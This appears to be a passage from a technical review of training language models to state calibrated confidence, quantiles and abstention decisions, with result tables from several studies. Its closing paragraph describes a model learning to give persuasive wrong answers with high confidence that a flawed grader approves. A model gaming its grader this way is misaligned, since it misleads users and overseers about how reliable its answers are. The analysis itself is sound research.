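Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to reason about a question, answer it, analyse its uncertainty and state its confidence. Their method, RLCR, uses the Brier-1 reward, which adds a Brier score to the usual reward for correctness. They trained the model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, some of which lacked one or both of the relevant paragraphs. They tested it on HotpotQA and six unfamiliar datasets covering trivia, maths, science and common sense.

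| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, unfamiliar | Calibration error, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The classifier is a second model of the same size, trained to predict whether the first model's answers are right. RLCR uses only one model and did slightly better. But on unfamiliar tasks, that model's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average, so a user who released only answers with stated confidence above 90% could not assume that 90% of them were right.

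Training on maths problems gave similar results. RLCR reduced the calibration error on maths from 0.26 to 0.10. Its accuracy was 72.7%, compared with 72.9% for rewarding correctness alone. The classifier had the same calibration error as RLCR but was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On unfamiliar tasks, RLCR had a calibration error of 0.25, compared with 0.49 for rewarding correctness alone, and its accuracy was 1.6 points lower.

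The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. When Damani and colleagues prompted the model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with RLCR had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis.

*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) repeated RLCR's maths training on three models. Compared with correctness-only training, RLCR reduced calibration error on unfamiliar tasks from 0.50 to 0.20 for Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.48 to 0.22 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.53 to 0.28 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. But maths accuracy fell by 2.0, 0.6 and 7.4 points, respectively. RLCR's Brier term doesn't change which answer is best in theory, but it can make training less effective.

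Their own method lowers the three calibration errors further, to 0.16, 0.17 and 0.19. The model also states a confidence in its reasoning. The reward penalises this second number when the answer is wrong, and penalises any gap between the two numbers when the answer is right. The combined reward is no longer a proper score. If both extra penalties have a weight of 1, a model that is 70% sure of its answer maximises its expected reward by stating 58%. Lowering the stated confidence helps while models are overconfident, but it would make a perfectly trained model underconfident, because the lopsided penalty again shifts the number it reports.

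A single confidence score may not be enough when the harm from an error depends on which answer is true. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends RLCR so that the model gives several answers, each with a probability. In one sample output, the model gives tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%. A doctor can then test first for the disease that would be most dangerous to miss. On a medical dataset, sets of three diagnoses contained 0.77 correct ones on average, compared with 0.65 for three separate samples from a model trained with ordinary RLCR. However, the first diagnosis in the set was right less often (43% compared with 55%).

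### A proper score for quantities

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, is a penalty for a whole distribution. Let F(z) be the reported probability that the outcome is at most z, and Q(τ) the reported quantile at level τ. For an outcome y,

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz = 2 ∫₀¹ L_τ(Q(τ), y) dτ.

Here 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome is at most z and 0 otherwise, and L_τ is the lopsided linear penalty, which equals τ per unit of underestimate and 1 − τ per unit of overestimate. The first integral adds up Brier penalties for the events "the task takes at most z hours", and the second adds up lopsided penalties at every quantile level. *Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting with Implicit Quantile Networks* (2021) credits the second form to Laio and Tamea.

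The two are equal because the penalties can be added up hour by hour. If an hour z is below the outcome, every quantile below z is too low and incurs a penalty of τ for that hour. These quantiles have levels from 0 to F(z), so their penalties total ∫τ dτ = F(z)²/2. If z is above the outcome, the quantiles above z are too high, and their penalties total (1 − F(z))²/2. Doubling these totals and adding them up over all z gives the first integral.

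Each lopsided penalty is lowest on average when its quantile is right, so a model scored on all of them does best by reporting its entire belief. For the 10-hour task, reporting the full lognormal distribution has an expected CRPS of 8.6. If the model put all its probability on one number, its lowest possible expected CRPS would be 11.3, at the median. Users can take from the full distribution whichever quantile fits how much worse one kind of error is for them than the other. A grader can also give high quantile levels more weight without changing the best report, as long as every level keeps some weight.

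### Scoring several samples together

A language model usually writes one number at a time, so a trainer needs a way to apply CRPS to samples. The Distribution-Aware Reward of Park and colleagues treats K sampled estimates p₁, …, p_K as a distribution and gives the group the score

R = −(1/K) Σₖ |pₖ − y| + (1/2K²) Σₖ Σₗ |pₖ − pₗ|.

The first term rewards estimates for being close to the outcome y, and the second rewards them for differing from each other. Each estimate then receives the group's score minus the score the group would have had without it.

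Suppose the outcome is 5 and the estimates are 3, 4 and 8. A squared-error reward gives them −4, −1 and −9, so it discourages the 8 most. The Distribution-Aware Reward gives them 0.11, 0.36 and 0.36. The 8 gets the same reward as the 4 because it is the only estimate above the outcome. The 3 gets a smaller reward because it adds little to a group that already contains a 4.

This reward made the 90% ranges much better calibrated and also improved the model's final estimate, which Park and colleagues computed by averaging 32 samples. The first two columns of results show rank correlations between estimates and outcomes, where higher is better. The last two show root mean squared errors for two molecular properties.

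| Training | Speed of GPU programs | Memory use of Python programs | Hydration energy | Lipophilicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.61 | 0.93 | 2.76 | 0.820 |
| Squared-error reward | 0.60 | 0.92 | 2.56 | 0.822 |
| Distribution-Aware Reward | 0.66 | 0.96 | 2.36 | 0.776 |

Adding a bonus for more random outputs to the squared-error reward didn't produce these gains, and it lowered the correlation for GPU programs to 0.52.

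The reward still favours ranges that are slightly too narrow, because the second sum includes each estimate's zero distance from itself. The expected reward is highest when the model samples from its belief with a share 1/(2K) cut off at each end. Park and colleagues used K = 12 samples, so each cut is about 4%. For the 10-hour task, a perfectly trained model would never write more than 56.5 hours, so an overseer couldn't find the 99% quantile of 102 hours by sampling. Dividing the second sum by 2K(K − 1) instead of 2K² would remove this bias.

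CRPS doesn't always help more than simpler scores. In *GPU Forecasters*, Khan, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B to assign probabilities to eight ranges of speedup for a new GPU program over a reference program. The untrained model's calibration error was 0.44. Training on correctness alone reduced it by 0.03, adding CRPS also reduced it by 0.03, and adding the Brier score reduced it by 0.11.

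The smaller scale of the CRPS term may explain part of this difference. In Khan and colleagues' formulas, a forecast that puts all its probability one range away from the truth loses 1 under the Brier score but only 0.14 under CRPS, so the CRPS term had less influence relative to the correctness reward. Their calibration measure also depends only on whether the exact range was right, while CRPS penalizes near misses less than distant ones.

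### Naming the quantile level in the prompt

A trainer can also ask for one quantile at a time. For each training task, she draws a level τ at random, states it in the prompt and scores the answer with the lopsided linear penalty for that level. If she draws levels uniformly between 0 and 1, the average penalty is half the CRPS of the distribution whose quantiles are the model's answers.

This works only if the model can see the level. Otherwise it would learn from the average penalty, which here is half a unit per hour for overestimates and underestimates alike, so it would always give the median, 10 hours for the 10-hour task. The trainer should also choose the level independently of the task. If hard jobs always came with high levels, the model could ignore the stated level and learn to overestimate hard jobs.

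Stating the quantile level in the prompt doesn't guarantee the model will use it. Group normalisation can cancel the penalty ratio, as it did with stated confidence targets, a problem RLEC was designed to fix. Separate answers may also contradict each other, for example if the 90% quantile comes out below the 75% quantile. *Quantile Regression with Large Language Models for Price Prediction* instead has the model output all the quantiles together and averages their lopsided penalties, which approximates CRPS. No published experiment appears to have trained a language model to write whichever quantile the prompt names.

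### Training a selector or training the decision

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on short factual questions. In one, reinforcement learning trained Qwen3-14B to answer or abstain according to a threshold stated in the prompt. In the other, the original model always proposed an answer, a separate selector estimated the probability that the answer was right, and software released it if that probability exceeded the threshold. At a threshold t, a right answer scored 1 − t, a wrong one −t and an abstention 0.

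The researchers trained the selector with a log score on 8,000 answers to 2,000 questions from TriviaQA, then calibrated it on 500 other questions. They compared it with a filter that needs less compute. This filter asked the original model whether its answer was true, and the researchers used the same 500 questions to calibrate the model's probability. The results below are averages over two thresholds, 65% and 85%. The error rates cover only the answers each method gave.

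| Method | Answered, TriviaQA | Errors, TriviaQA | Score, TriviaQA | Answered, NQ-Open | Errors, NQ-Open | Score, NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model's filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| Selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |
| Best reinforcement learning variant | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
| Always abstain | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

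On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions with fewer errors. Most of the extra answers came at the 85% threshold, where the original filter released only two of 2,000. The selector did better because it learned better signs of a wrong answer. When Terven and colleagues used the same 8,000 labels only to recalibrate the original model's probability, the score didn't improve.

The selector failed on NQ-Open, a second set of questions that it hadn't trained on. It still ranked right answers above wrong ones better than the original filter did, but it overestimated how likely answers were to be right. At the 65% threshold, only 54% of its released answers were right, so always abstaining would have scored higher.

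The four reinforcement learning variants differed in how many responses they compared at once, whether each question appeared with one threshold or three, and whether the penalty followed the stated threshold. None of these changes gave a consistent gain across three training runs. One difficulty is that if every sampled response is an answer, a higher threshold lowers all the rewards equally, and subtracting the group mean removes the change. Raising the stated threshold from 65% to 85% also had little effect, reducing the share of questions answered by 2.0 points when the penalty followed the threshold and by 2.2 points when the penalty stayed fixed.

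Training the decision directly may still work. Each reinforcement learning run used only 504 questions, and Wei and colleagues' abstention training more than halved their model's wrong answers. Direct training also produces a single system, with no second model to run after each answer and no external threshold for a user to set badly. If developers know in advance how bad each kind of error is, the model only needs to learn which side of the threshold each case falls on. That may be easier for a small model than learning accurate probabilities for every case.

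RLCR weakens the argument for a single system, because one model gives both the answer and the confidence, and ordinary code can apply the threshold. Training also doesn't need to distort the reported confidence when the relative severity of errors is known, since a proper scoring rule can put most of its weight near the relevant threshold. Direct training is therefore most attractive for a narrow decision where that severity is stable. If the severity may change or several people will use the report, the developer would have to retrain such a model for each new threshold, and an auditor could not check its calibration from answers and abstentions alone.

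### Missing outcomes and wrong grades

Every method here needs outcomes to score forecasts against. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines a forecast partly by whether someone can later check it. Some questions, such as whether a proposed policy would have prevented a past crisis, never get an answer. Others go unanswered because of a decision based on the forecast. If a team holds back every change with a reported risk above 10%, nobody learns whether those changes would have caused outages, so a model that reports 40% for changes with a true risk of 15% gets no correction. The team could release a few of the held-back changes at random, preferably in a test environment, and give those outcomes extra weight in training to represent the rest.

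A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. If a warning of an outage leads engineers to fix the fault, the outage doesn't happen and the score penalises the warning. Xu and colleagues list this feedback among the problems that future work needs to solve.

When the grader makes mistakes, a proper score rewards a model for reporting the probability that the grader will approve its answer, not the probability that the answer is right. Suppose an automatic grader rejects 20% of right answers and all wrong ones. A model that is 90% sure of an answer should then report 72%, and software with a 75% threshold would withhold the answer even though 90% is high enough for release. Terven and colleagues' grader accepted only exact matches with a list of reference answers. They reviewed an unrepresentative sample that included 62 responses the grader had marked wrong, and judged 40 of them to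 be right. After the corrections, the selector kept its advantage on TriviaQA. Its score on NQ-Open rose from −0.012 to −0.004, too close to zero to tell whether it was worse than always abstaining.

If the grader's error rates are known and constant, a developer can convert the model's reports back into probabilities of being right. Errors that depend on the answer are harder to handle. Under Brier-1, the model scores highest by choosing the answer the grader is most likely to approve. If the grader favours persuasive wrong answers, the model can learn to give them with high confidence, and its reports will look perfectly calibrated when the same grader checks them.
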